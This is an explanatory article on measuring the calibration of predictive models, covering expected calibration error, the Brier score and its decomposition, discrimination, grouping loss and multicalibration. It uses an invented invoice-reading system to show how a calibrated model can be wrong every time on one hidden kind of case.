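# Calibrated uncertainty in predictive models, and confident errors that recur

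## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A predictive model takes a description of a case and guesses something unknown, such as whether a scan shows disease, which digit a photograph contains, or the answer to a question. Many models also return a probability with the guess. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and what turns out to be true. Weather forecasters needed the idea before machine learning existed, and a standard score for probability forecasts comes from a paper that Glenn Brier published in *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. Researchers now apply the same tests to image classifiers, hospital risk scores for patients, and the large language models behind chatbots.

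Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days. If it rains on about 70 of those days, the forecasts are calibrated. If it rains on only 50, the forecaster was overconfident, and if it rains on 85, underconfident. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts rather than a single forecast, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with either outcome on any given day.

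For a predictive model, confidence is the probability the model gives that its own prediction is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for perfect calibration in a form that much later work uses:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. A model is overconfident if fewer of its predictions are correct than its confidence implies, and underconfident if more are.

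A risk score gives the chance of an event, so it has to be converted into the chance that a prediction is right. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe a diagnosis system that assigns 1,000 patients a 0.1 probability of cancer. If the system is calibrated, about 100 of them should have it. A risk of 0.1 amounts to predicting "no cancer" with confidence 0.9. If 200 of the patients have cancer, that prediction was right only 80% of the time, and the system was overconfident even though its risk score was low. Errors of this size can change treatment. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that a doctor would handle a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease differently from one with a 30% chance, although a yes-or-no classifier would label both as probably healthy.

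### Where the confidence figure comes from

A classifier computes a score for each possible class and converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The largest of these is its confidence in the class it picks. Rudner and Toner give two reasons for not taking that number at face value. First, training aims at correct outputs, and although the usual training objective penalises confident mistakes to some extent, it doesn't guarantee that a prediction made with 99.9% confidence is more likely to be right than one made with 95%. Second, because the numbers must sum to one, a classifier that reads handwritten digits has to spread its probability over the ten digits even when the image shows a squashed insect instead of a digit.

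Language models also assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as they produce it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer, which is usually corrected for length because long answers would otherwise always look improbable.

A second way to measure a language model's confidence is to have the model state it. This verbalised confidence is a figure or phrase in the model's text, such as "I am 80% sure". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it because many commercial providers do not release the internal probabilities. Models were prompted to give a whole number from 0 to 100 after each four-option question, and were told that 25 meant a random guess.

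The remaining method is to measure agreement across repeated answers. If an operator asks a language model the same question ten times and seven of the answers match, 0.7 can be used as the confidence in that answer. Some methods combine agreement with verbalised confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the majority answer from several runs (four by default) and averages the verbalised confidence of the runs that agree on it.

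These routes can give very different numbers for the same answer. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that output probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they come directly from the model's learned distribution and do not depend on how well the model reports its own uncertainty. An experiment by Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, makes that advantage look smaller. They took answers from five open language models on four question sets and measured each answer's token probability, changing only the text that came before it. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The probabilities after the bare question were too low for the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while those after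 the original prompt were too high in all 20. A claim that a language model is overconfident therefore needs to specify which confidence was measured and how.

### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

Take a model that has made 100 predictions and has used only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
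| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0 |

At 0.6 the model is calibrated. At 0.9 it is overconfident by ten percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert a_m - c_m \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of groups, $n_m$ the size of group $m$, $a_m$ the share of the group's predictions that are right and $c_m$ their average confidence. For the example this gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Most models return a continuous range of confidence values instead of two, so analysts first sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins. They commonly use ten or fifteen bins of equal width.

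A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of predictions that are correct on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one below it, at (0.9, 0.8). The diagram shows the direction and location of each error, which ECE does not. Guo and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how many predictions each point represents, so they print a histogram of the confidences alongside it.

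### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A right prediction at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81, so a mistake at that confidence counts 81 times as much as a success. In the example, the 60 predictions at 0.9 add 48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 = 10.2, and the 40 at 0.6 add 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 9.6. The total is 19.8, which divided by 100 predictions gives a score of 0.198.

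Squaring has a purpose. Let the true chance of being right be $q$ and the reported confidence $p$. The expected cost of one prediction is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero only at $p = q$, so reporting the true probability gives the best (lowest) expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, or strictly proper if the true probability is the only report that achieves the minimum. With $q = 0.8$, the expected score is 0.16 for reporting 0.8, 0.17 for reporting 0.9 and 0.20 for reporting 1.

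The absolute distance between $p$ and $y$ would be a bad substitute for the squared distance because it rewards exaggeration. When $q = 0.8$, reporting that probability gives an average penalty of 0.32, while claiming certainty gives only 0.20. ECE is not proper either, as *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes. A model can bring its ECE to zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every prediction, even if it could have told which predictions were more likely to be correct.

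### What the Brier score is made of

A. H. Murphy published a way of splitting the Brier score into three parts in 1973. With $\bar{a}$ for the overall share right, and with every prediction in a group carrying the same confidence, the split is exact:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(c_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(a_m - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

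It is easiest to read from the right. The model was right 72 times in 100, so uncertainty is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. Someone who knew only the model's overall record would get this score by giving 0.72 as the confidence for every prediction. Uncertainty is largest when right and wrong predictions are equally common, and zero when all predictions are right or all are wrong.

Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort cases into groups with different success rates. The group at 0.9 was right more often than average (0.8 against 0.72) and the group at 0.6 less often, so resolution is 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. Higher resolution is better, so the term has a minus sign.

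The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a higher value means a less reliable model. Here it is 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006. Subtracting the resolution term and adding the uncertainty term gives a Brier score of 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198.

Most of the Brier score does not measure calibration. Two equally well calibrated models can have very different Brier scores if they are tested on questions of different difficulty, so a low score is poor evidence of calibration unless its reliability component is also reported.

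### Discrimination

Resolution is related to discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

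The example contains 72 right and 28 wrong predictions, which form 2,016 right-wrong pairs. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 768 pairs, the wrong one does in 288, and the two tie in 960. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62, which is modest.

Changing the confidence figures while leaving the predictions alone brings out what each measure responds to.

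| Confidence attached to the same 100 predictions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 and 0.6 for 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 for 60 and 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 for all | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.5 |

Lowering 0.9 to 0.8 fixes the calibration without changing the ranking. Giving every prediction 0.72 also produces an ECE of zero, but has the worst Brier score of the three and an AUROC no better than chance. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 0.5 for every picture in a collection of half dogs and half cats, which is calibrated but useless. When accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can also produce a deceptively low ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in the measure it reports.

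A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gave 0.60 to every correct answer and 0.55 to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, but the answers given 0.60 would always be right and those given 0.55 always wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) considers ranking less useful than calibration in deployment, though that depends on the use. An operator who sends the least certain tenth of cases to a person needs only the ranking, while a clinic that treats everyone whose risk exceeds 30% needs the risk estimates themselves to be accurate.

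### Weaknesses of the expected calibration error

ECE remains the most widely used measure of calibration, but it has defects. One is that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. If 30 of the 40 predictions at 0.6 in the example were right, instead of 24, the model would be overconfident by 0.10 at the upper level and underconfident by 0.15 at the lower, and its ECE would be 0.12. An analyst who put all 100 predictions into a single bin would find an average confidence of 0.78 and 78 right answers, and would report an ECE of zero.

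Kumar and colleagues proved that for any choice of bins, and any model whose output runs continuously from 0 to 1, there is some distribution of data on which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49. This is a worst case constructed for the proof, and the gap they measured on real images was smaller. They tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, using a close relative of ECE that squares the gaps. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true value was at least twice as large. Errors can also cancel between different kinds of case that share a confidence level, and no choice of bins prevents this. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) lists this inability to detect differences between subsets of the data as a drawback of every average measure of calibration.

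Using more bins creates a different problem, because each bin then holds fewer predictions and the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy depends more on chance. ECE counts a gap in either direction as positive, so chance gaps add up instead of canceling out. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences imitated those of a real image classifier. They drew a million samples of 200 predictions each and computed ECE for each sample with 15 equal-width bins. The true calibration error was zero, but the measured ECE was systematically well above zero.

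In the 100-prediction example, chance would also produce an ECE of about 0.04 on average, even if the model's true success rates were 0.9 on the group of 60 and 0.6 on the group of 40. The observed 0.06 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. The upper group gives stronger evidence, because the model got 48 answers right where 54 would be expected, with a standard deviation of about 2.3.

Results also depend on how the analyst draws the bins. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) ranked several methods for correcting confidence, then repeated the ranking with between 10 and 50 bins. With equal-width bins, the rankings agreed poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.37 (1 would be identical order). Bins with equal numbers of predictions raised this only to 0.59. Roelofs and colleagues also found equal-count bins less biased, and found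 that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. In their comparison of ten image classifiers, standard ECE identified the best correction method for only three, while a variant that chooses the number of bins from the data identified it for seven.

So cancellation lowers the measured error while sampling noise raises it, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) argues that any estimate must allow for both. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that, for models with continuous output, no method can estimate the squared form of ECE accurately for every possible distribution of data, however large the sample. Chatterjee and Barber's substitute sorts the predictions by confidence, takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each, multiplies each difference by its neighbour's, and averages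 the products. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the products average zero. On average the result never exceeds the true squared error, and it comes close when miscalibration varies smoothly with confidence, which Chatterjee and Barber consider a mild assumption for standard classifiers. A model that returns only a few distinct values, like the one in the example, avoids the binning problem, so only sampling noise remains.

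### Calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches that share, and either can improve while the other gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network from 2016 on the same photographs. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while the older one was close to calibrated. In another of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

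A model's calibration can also change while its accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence by dividing all its raw scores by one constant before they become probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) observes that this doesn't affect accuracy. The confidence changes, but the class with the highest score remains the same.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion, though one of the main comparisons is weaker than it looks. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private questions to 15 models, three times each, and concluded that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. They based this on Brier scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (83% accurate) and Claude Opus 4.6 (76%) both scored 0.103 after rounding. The Brier score measures more than calibration, so a tie to three decimal places is weak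 evidence. Their ECE figures are better evidence. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy (71% and 69%), but their ECEs were 0.083 and 0.198. With 200 questions, each ECE includes some sampling noise, but the difference between the two is several times the variation from run to run.

An accuracy table therefore cannot replace a calibration test, but the developers of many language models publish only accuracy tables. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks for all nine but no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included calibration.

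## How can a calibrated model be wrong every time on one kind of case?

A calibration test counts wrong answers regardless of which ones they are. Suppose a company uses a system to read the amount due from 10,000 supplier invoices. The system gives every reading a confidence of 0.95, and 9,500 readings are right. The 500 errors could be distributed in many ways, including these two.

| | Version A | Version B |
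|---|---|---|
| 400 invoices with layout X | about 20 wrong | all 400 wrong |
| 9,600 other invoices | about 480 wrong | 100 wrong |
| Share right overall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

In version A, the errors are random. In version B, the system misreads every invoice with layout X, perhaps because it mistakes the subtotal for the total, and the other 100 errors are random. AUROC is 0.5 in both versions, and each reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal.

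Version B is miscalibrated on both layout X and the other invoices. On layout X it is overconfident by 95 percentage points, so it gets 380 fewer answers right than its confidence implies. On the other invoices it is right 99% of the time, which makes it underconfident by 4 points, and it gets 380 more answers right than its confidence implies. The two errors cancel, and no choice of confidence bins would separate them.

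In a medical example from *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022), a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of patients, and 60% of them have cancer. The set could still consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do.

### How large can the hidden group be?

Let $c$ be the confidence and $g$ the share of predictions at that confidence that belong to a group the model always gets wrong. Even if every prediction outside the group is right, the overall share right is only $1-g$. Calibration requires that share to equal $c$, so

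$$g \le 1 - c$$

An always-wrong group can therefore make up as much as 10% of the predictions at confidence 0.9, 5% at 0.95 and 1% at 0.99. The system could stay calibrated with up to 500 layout X invoices, but at 500 it would have to read all the others correctly.

The group can be larger if the model sometimes gets it right. If the model's accuracy on the group is $a$, with $a$ below $c$, the group's largest possible share is $(1-c)/(1-a)$. At confidence 0.95, a layout that the system misreads half the time could make up 10% of the invoices. The group can also be larger if an analyst accepts a small calibration error. With an overall gap of 0.02 at confidence 0.95, an always-wrong group could make up 7%.

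When a model uses many confidence levels, the limit applies at each one, and the always-wrong cases can add up to the model's whole error rate. Better models have a lower limit in percentage terms, but a million documents read at confidence 0.99 can still include 10,000 always-wrong cases.

A calibrated model can be wrong every time on one kind of case when it fails to use a feature that separates those cases from the ones it gets right. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) states formally that a model can ignore part of its input and stay calibrated, provided its output for the cases it does not distinguish matches their average. Statisticians call the resulting error the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a second way of splitting the Brier score, into the sum of a calibration loss, the grouping loss, and an irreducible loss due to chance. If $Q$ is the true probability that the prediction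 on a given case is right, and $C$ is the share right among all cases with the same confidence, the grouping loss is the average of $(Q-C)^2$.

In version A, $Q$ is 0.95 for every invoice, so the grouping loss is zero and the whole Brier score of 0.0475 comes from chance. In version B, $Q$ is 0 on layout X and about 0.99 elsewhere. The grouping loss is 0.04 × 0.95² + 0.96 × 0.04², or about 0.038, which is nearly four fifths of the Brier score.

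Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, only whether each reading turned out right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore divide cases with the same confidence into regions and compare their success rates. Differences between regions give a lower bound on the grouping loss, which they used to detect this loss in existing image and language models. The method misses differences inside a region, and *Experts Don't Cheat* notes that an upper bound is hard to obtain. This kind of test can reveal a hidden group, but one may still exist if the test finds nothing.

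### Why repetition changes the harm

If a supplier sends ten invoices, the chance that the system misreads all ten in version A is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. In version B, the system is certain to misread all ten if the supplier uses layout X.

If each of 1,000 suppliers sends ten invoices, version A misreads at least one invoice from about 400 suppliers, but four or more from only about one supplier. Version B misreads invoices from about 135 suppliers, but 40 of them use layout X, and it misreads all ten of their invoices. The company may notice a single wrong reading because it differs from the supplier's other nine, but it has no correct readings from these 40 suppliers to compare with.

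Whether this matters depends on who bears the cost. If each misreading costs the company 20 dollars to correct, the total is 10,000 dollars in either version, exactly as the average confidence predicts. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) treats precise estimation of losses as one meaning of calibration, and the choice of groups for which to require it as a separate question. An operator who pools thousands of decisions and cares only about the total has good reason to require only average calibration. Version B even has an advantage, since one repair would remove 400 errors.

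However, the argument holds only if every error costs the same. If an invoice with layout X is worth ten times as much as any other, version B misreads invoices holding 30% of the total value, and version A 5%. The errors must also be independent, because otherwise their total is hard to predict. In version A, if each reading has its own 5% chance of error, the number of errors in 10,000 readings will usually stay within 45 of 500. In version B, the number depends on how many invoices with layout X arrive. If they double to 800 while the total stays at 10,000, the system makes about 900 errors, and its accuracy falls to 91% while its confidence remains at 95%. Finally, the company can pool results across suppliers, but a supplier with layout X doesn't benefit from accurate readings of other suppliers' invoices.

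### Retries, votes and thresholds

An operator might run the system several times on each invoice and take the majority reading. If each run had an independent 5% chance of error, a majority of three would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, explains that this benefit requires the voters' errors to be uncorrelated and each voter to do better than chance. If the errors are correlated, the majority can be wrong more often than the average voter, but never more than twice as often.

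Version A's errors are scattered over invoices, but repeated runs on the same page are not guaranteed to be independent, since a smudge that spoils one reading may spoil every rerun. On layout X, the system returns the same wrong amount each time. If the operator uses output consistency as the confidence, that confidence rises from 0.95 to 1 on the invoices the system always gets wrong.

The mathematics of voting shows how little extra runs can add. For $N$ voters who are each right with probability $p$, and whose correctness has average pairwise correlation $\rho$, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of voters who are right:

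$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

As the number of runs $N$ grows, the variance of the vote share levels off at $p(1-p)\rho$, which is zero only if the runs are uncorrelated. If the 100 scattered errors in version B change at random from run to run, the correlation between two runs is 0.79 and the variance levels off at 0.038, which is again the grouping loss. By a formula in *Odds Law* (2026), the vote share from any number of such runs is no steadier than the share from 1/0.79, or about 1.3, independent runs. *Odds Law* also proves that, as runs are added, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the probability that some shared cause pushes accuracy below one half. Here the shared cause is layout X, so voting removes the 100 scattered errors and leaves the 400 on layout X. The error rate falls from 5% to 4%, and adding more runs doesn't lower it further.

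Language models can be just as repetitive. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters and Llama for 84–90%, and running a model five times worked no better than running it once on the worst-served group. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues sampled 15 more answers to each quiz question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 matched the original in meaning. A standard check that measures disagreement among sampled answers separated right answers from the other errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. This is partly true by definition, since these errors contain no disagreement to measure, but an operator who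 relies on reruns will still miss them.

Checking a model's answers with a different model catches more errors than running the same model again, though how many more is unclear. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

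These results are compatible because the 9.6% measures how often a second model shares the first one's error, while the 87% covers only questions that several models had already failed. The vote was also compared with the best model, which is a demanding standard because an operator needs an answer key to know which model that is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates the benefit of voting by combining a mathematical model with correlations measured between open-weight models from different families. For agents that are right 80% of the time, a majority vote would keep between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error, even with an unlimited number of agents. The benefit may also shrink as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more correlated errors.

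A confidence threshold removes only errors with low confidence, because the operator accepts every reading above it and sends the rest to a person. In version B all readings have confidence 0.95, so any threshold accepts all of them or none. Adding a statistical guarantee to the threshold does not change this. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a method for financial documents in which the operator picks an error budget, then sets the threshold on held-out data so that, with a stated probability, the error rate among accepted fields stays within the budget. With a budget of 6% and enough held-out data, both versions of the invoice system would pass, because the budget limits only the average error rate over all accepted fields.

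Raising the threshold helps if the model is calibrated at high confidence, because of the $1-c$ limit. Above a threshold of 0.99, an always-wrong group can be at most 1% of what the operator accepts. But a threshold can lower accuracy within a group. Suppose a model reads 40 of 100 documents of one kind correctly at confidence 0.7 and misreads the other 60 at 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 rejects all the correct readings and accepts all the wrong ones, so accuracy on the accepted documents falls from 40% to zero. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstaining at low confidence can widen accuracy gaps between groups, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that accuracy may even fall for the groups that already have the worst results. It is plausible for a model to be more confident when it is wrong, as in the example. In a test on cheques, *CARLAR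 Influence* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's confidence was higher on one recurring type of error than overall, though Claude's was lower.

### What happens after acceptance

*FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) found confident errors concentrated in small regions of some data sets. It argues that such errors are the least likely to be inspected and the most likely to affect later decisions. The paper gives this as a motivation and did not measure it, but the way companies process documents makes it plausible. According to *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), people usually review the invoice fields with low confidence and the rest are accepted without review. It adds that many extraction errors come from problems the model cannot observe, such as an ambiguous layout.

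A wrong amount that the company accepts enters the payment run, the budget and the supplier's history. Checking new invoices against that history might catch a lone error in version A. In version B, the history for layout X contains the same mistake throughout, so a new misreading may look normal.

Training data is affected in a similar way if the company trains its next model on the accepted readings. In version A, about 20 of the 400 labels for layout X are wrong, and a model can still learn the right rule from the other 380. In version B, all 400 are wrong, and the data contains no corrected examples of layout X because reviewers correct only the readings flagged by the threshold. If the company also uses accepted readings as the truth in its next calibration test, layout X will appear to have no errors.

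### Calibration within groups and multicalibration

The direct remedy is to demand calibration separately inside each group. For a group $S$, the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p,\; X \in S) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where $X$ is the case. Version B fails this as soon as someone tests layout X by itself. For financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends a calibration report for each document category. It also recommends measuring confidence on the unit that the operator uses, since high confidence in each token does not make it likely that the system has correctly told a debit from a credit.

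Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated on every group in a large specified family. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2018 as *Multicalibration*. They were concerned about discrimination. For example, a lender's model could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage and be calibrated on that community as a whole, while giving too low a probability to the members who would have repaid.

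Their definition allows a tolerance $\alpha$. A predictor is $\alpha$-calibrated on a group if, after setting aside at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the group, the average true probability among the remaining members who receive a prediction $v$ is within $\alpha$ of $v$, for every value of $v$. It is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the family. Groups may overlap, and the family can be very large. One of their example families contains every group that a combination of four attributes can describe, which is about 3.7 million groups if there are 50 yes-or-no attributes.

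Okoroafor (2026) notes in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that recalibrating each group in turn fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list, because correcting one group can miscalibrate another. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead search the family for a group and a predicted value with a gap above the tolerance, shift those predictions, and repeat until no such gap remains. They prove that the process ends and barely reduces accuracy. If the family included layout X, applying this method to version B would lower its confidence on that layout to near zero and raise it to about 0.99 elsewhere. The system would still misread the amounts on layout X, but a confidence threshold would now send them to a person.

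The guarantee covers only the groups in the family. Suppose the company records each invoice's country but not its layout, and the 400 invoices with layout X are among 5,000 from one country. The system is right on 91% of that country's invoices, a gap of 4 points, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.05. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) both criticise multicalibration for relying on groups chosen in advance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) expects users to list as many groups as they can think of, but they can't list a layout that nobody has noticed. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, say in *MCGrad* (2025) that industry has made little use of multicalibration partly because groups must be specified by hand.

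Finding errors in small groups also takes many labels, which are readings that a person has verified. Ten verified invoices with layout X, all misread, would be enough to show the problem, but layout X makes up only 4% of invoices, so finding ten takes about 250 random checks. For a layout that makes up 0.1% of invoices, it takes about 10,000. Searching many groups also requires stronger evidence for each one. If the true accuracy is 95%, the chance of three errors in three checks is 1 in 8,000, which is convincing for a single layout that was already suspected. But among 3.7 million groups with three checks each, chance alone would produce more than 400 such results.

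*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves how many labels are needed in the worst case to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$. For plain calibration, the number is proportional to about $1/\varepsilon^2$, since a model can predict the overall average for every case. For multicalibration, it is proportional to about $1/\varepsilon^3$ when the family of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. This measure weights each group's gap by the group's size, so layout X counts for 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038, and the model could meet a tolerance of 0.05 despite its errors on that layout. For a layout one tenth as common, the tolerance would have to be ten times tighter, and the worst-case number of labels would rise about a thousandfold. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) avoids the weighting by also reporting the highest ECE within any single group. Layout X would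 score 0.95 on that measure whatever its size, but measuring this would still require enough verified invoices with that layout.

Dividing cases more finely does not remove the need to choose groups. Exact guarantees for each individual are impossible without assumptions about the data, which is the starting point of *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019). Auditing someone else's model can also be hard. Okoroafor proves that for some families of groups, even approximating a given model's multicalibration error is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. An efficient algorithm can still train a multicalibrated model for the same family.

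## When are predictive systems confidently wrong?

The invoice system is invented, but researchers have found confident errors in real systems too. These errors appear when one possible outcome is rare, when a model is given data unlike the data it was built on, and when one model evaluates another's answers. Short-range rain forecasts are the best-known example of well-calibrated confidence.

### Rare outcomes

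Large computers keep a record of their activity, called a log, and many operators use a model to check it for signs of a fault. Most entries are usually normal. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, studied detectors that read a short sequence of entries and label it normal or anomalous. They tested five designs, from small neural networks to the language model GPT-2, on logs from four supercomputers. Between 0.49% and 32% of the data was anomalous, depending on the log. They split each log by date and kept the latest fifth for testing.

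Their main measure is confidence on error (CoE), the average confidence of the predictions that turn out to be wrong:

$$\mathrm{CoE} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} c_i$$

Here $E$ is the set of wrong predictions and $c_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$. A detector that picks the more probable of two labels has a confidence of at least 0.5, so its CoE lies between 0.5 and 1.

One experiment varied the size of a simple network. Accuracy stayed above 99.9% and ECE very small at every size, but CoE rose steadily from 0.90 to nearly 0.99. Li and colleagues conclude that correct predictions dominate the usual calibration measures, which hides what happens on the few errors, and that larger models may make the problem worse.

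In another experiment, CoE fell from 0.98 to 0.90 while ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.17 when the detector read 30 entries at a time instead of 5. Accuracy stayed above 98% throughout. A model that is wrong less than 2% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2 percentage points on average, so if this ECE covers the same predictions as the accuracy, most of it must come from correct predictions made with too little confidence. An operator who reduced that ECE would mainly be raising confidence, possibly on the errors as well.

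The detectors' most confident errors were missed anomalies. On one of the four logs, their confidence when they missed an anomaly often exceeded 0.9, while their confidence in false alarms was much closer to 0.5. Missed anomalies are also usually more harmful, since a false alarm brings the entry to someone's attention. The most effective change to training was class weighting, which penalizes mistakes on anomalous examples more heavily. It cut the average confidence on missed anomalies from 0.996 to 0.718. Training the detector on more anomalies or fewer normal entries made little difference.

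### What a high confidence on error proves

A detector that gives every prediction 0.999 confidence and is right 999 times in 1,000 is perfectly calibrated. Its CoE is also 0.999, so a high CoE doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated.

It is possible to work out what value to expect. If a model is calibrated, a prediction with confidence $c$ is wrong with probability $1-c$, so the expected CoE is approximately

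$$\mathrm{CoE}_{\text{cal}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)}{\sum_i (1-c_i)}$$

This is an average of the confidences that gives more weight to the low ones, so it can't exceed their plain average, which equals the accuracy for a calibrated model. A CoE clearly above the model's accuracy is therefore evidence of overconfidence, while a lower one needs to be compared with the formula's value.

For the model from the start of the report, which made 60 predictions at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6, the formula gives 15/22, or about 0.68. The model actually made 12 errors at 0.9 and 16 at 0.6, so its CoE is 0.73. This is 0.05 higher than the formula's result because the model was overconfident at 0.9.

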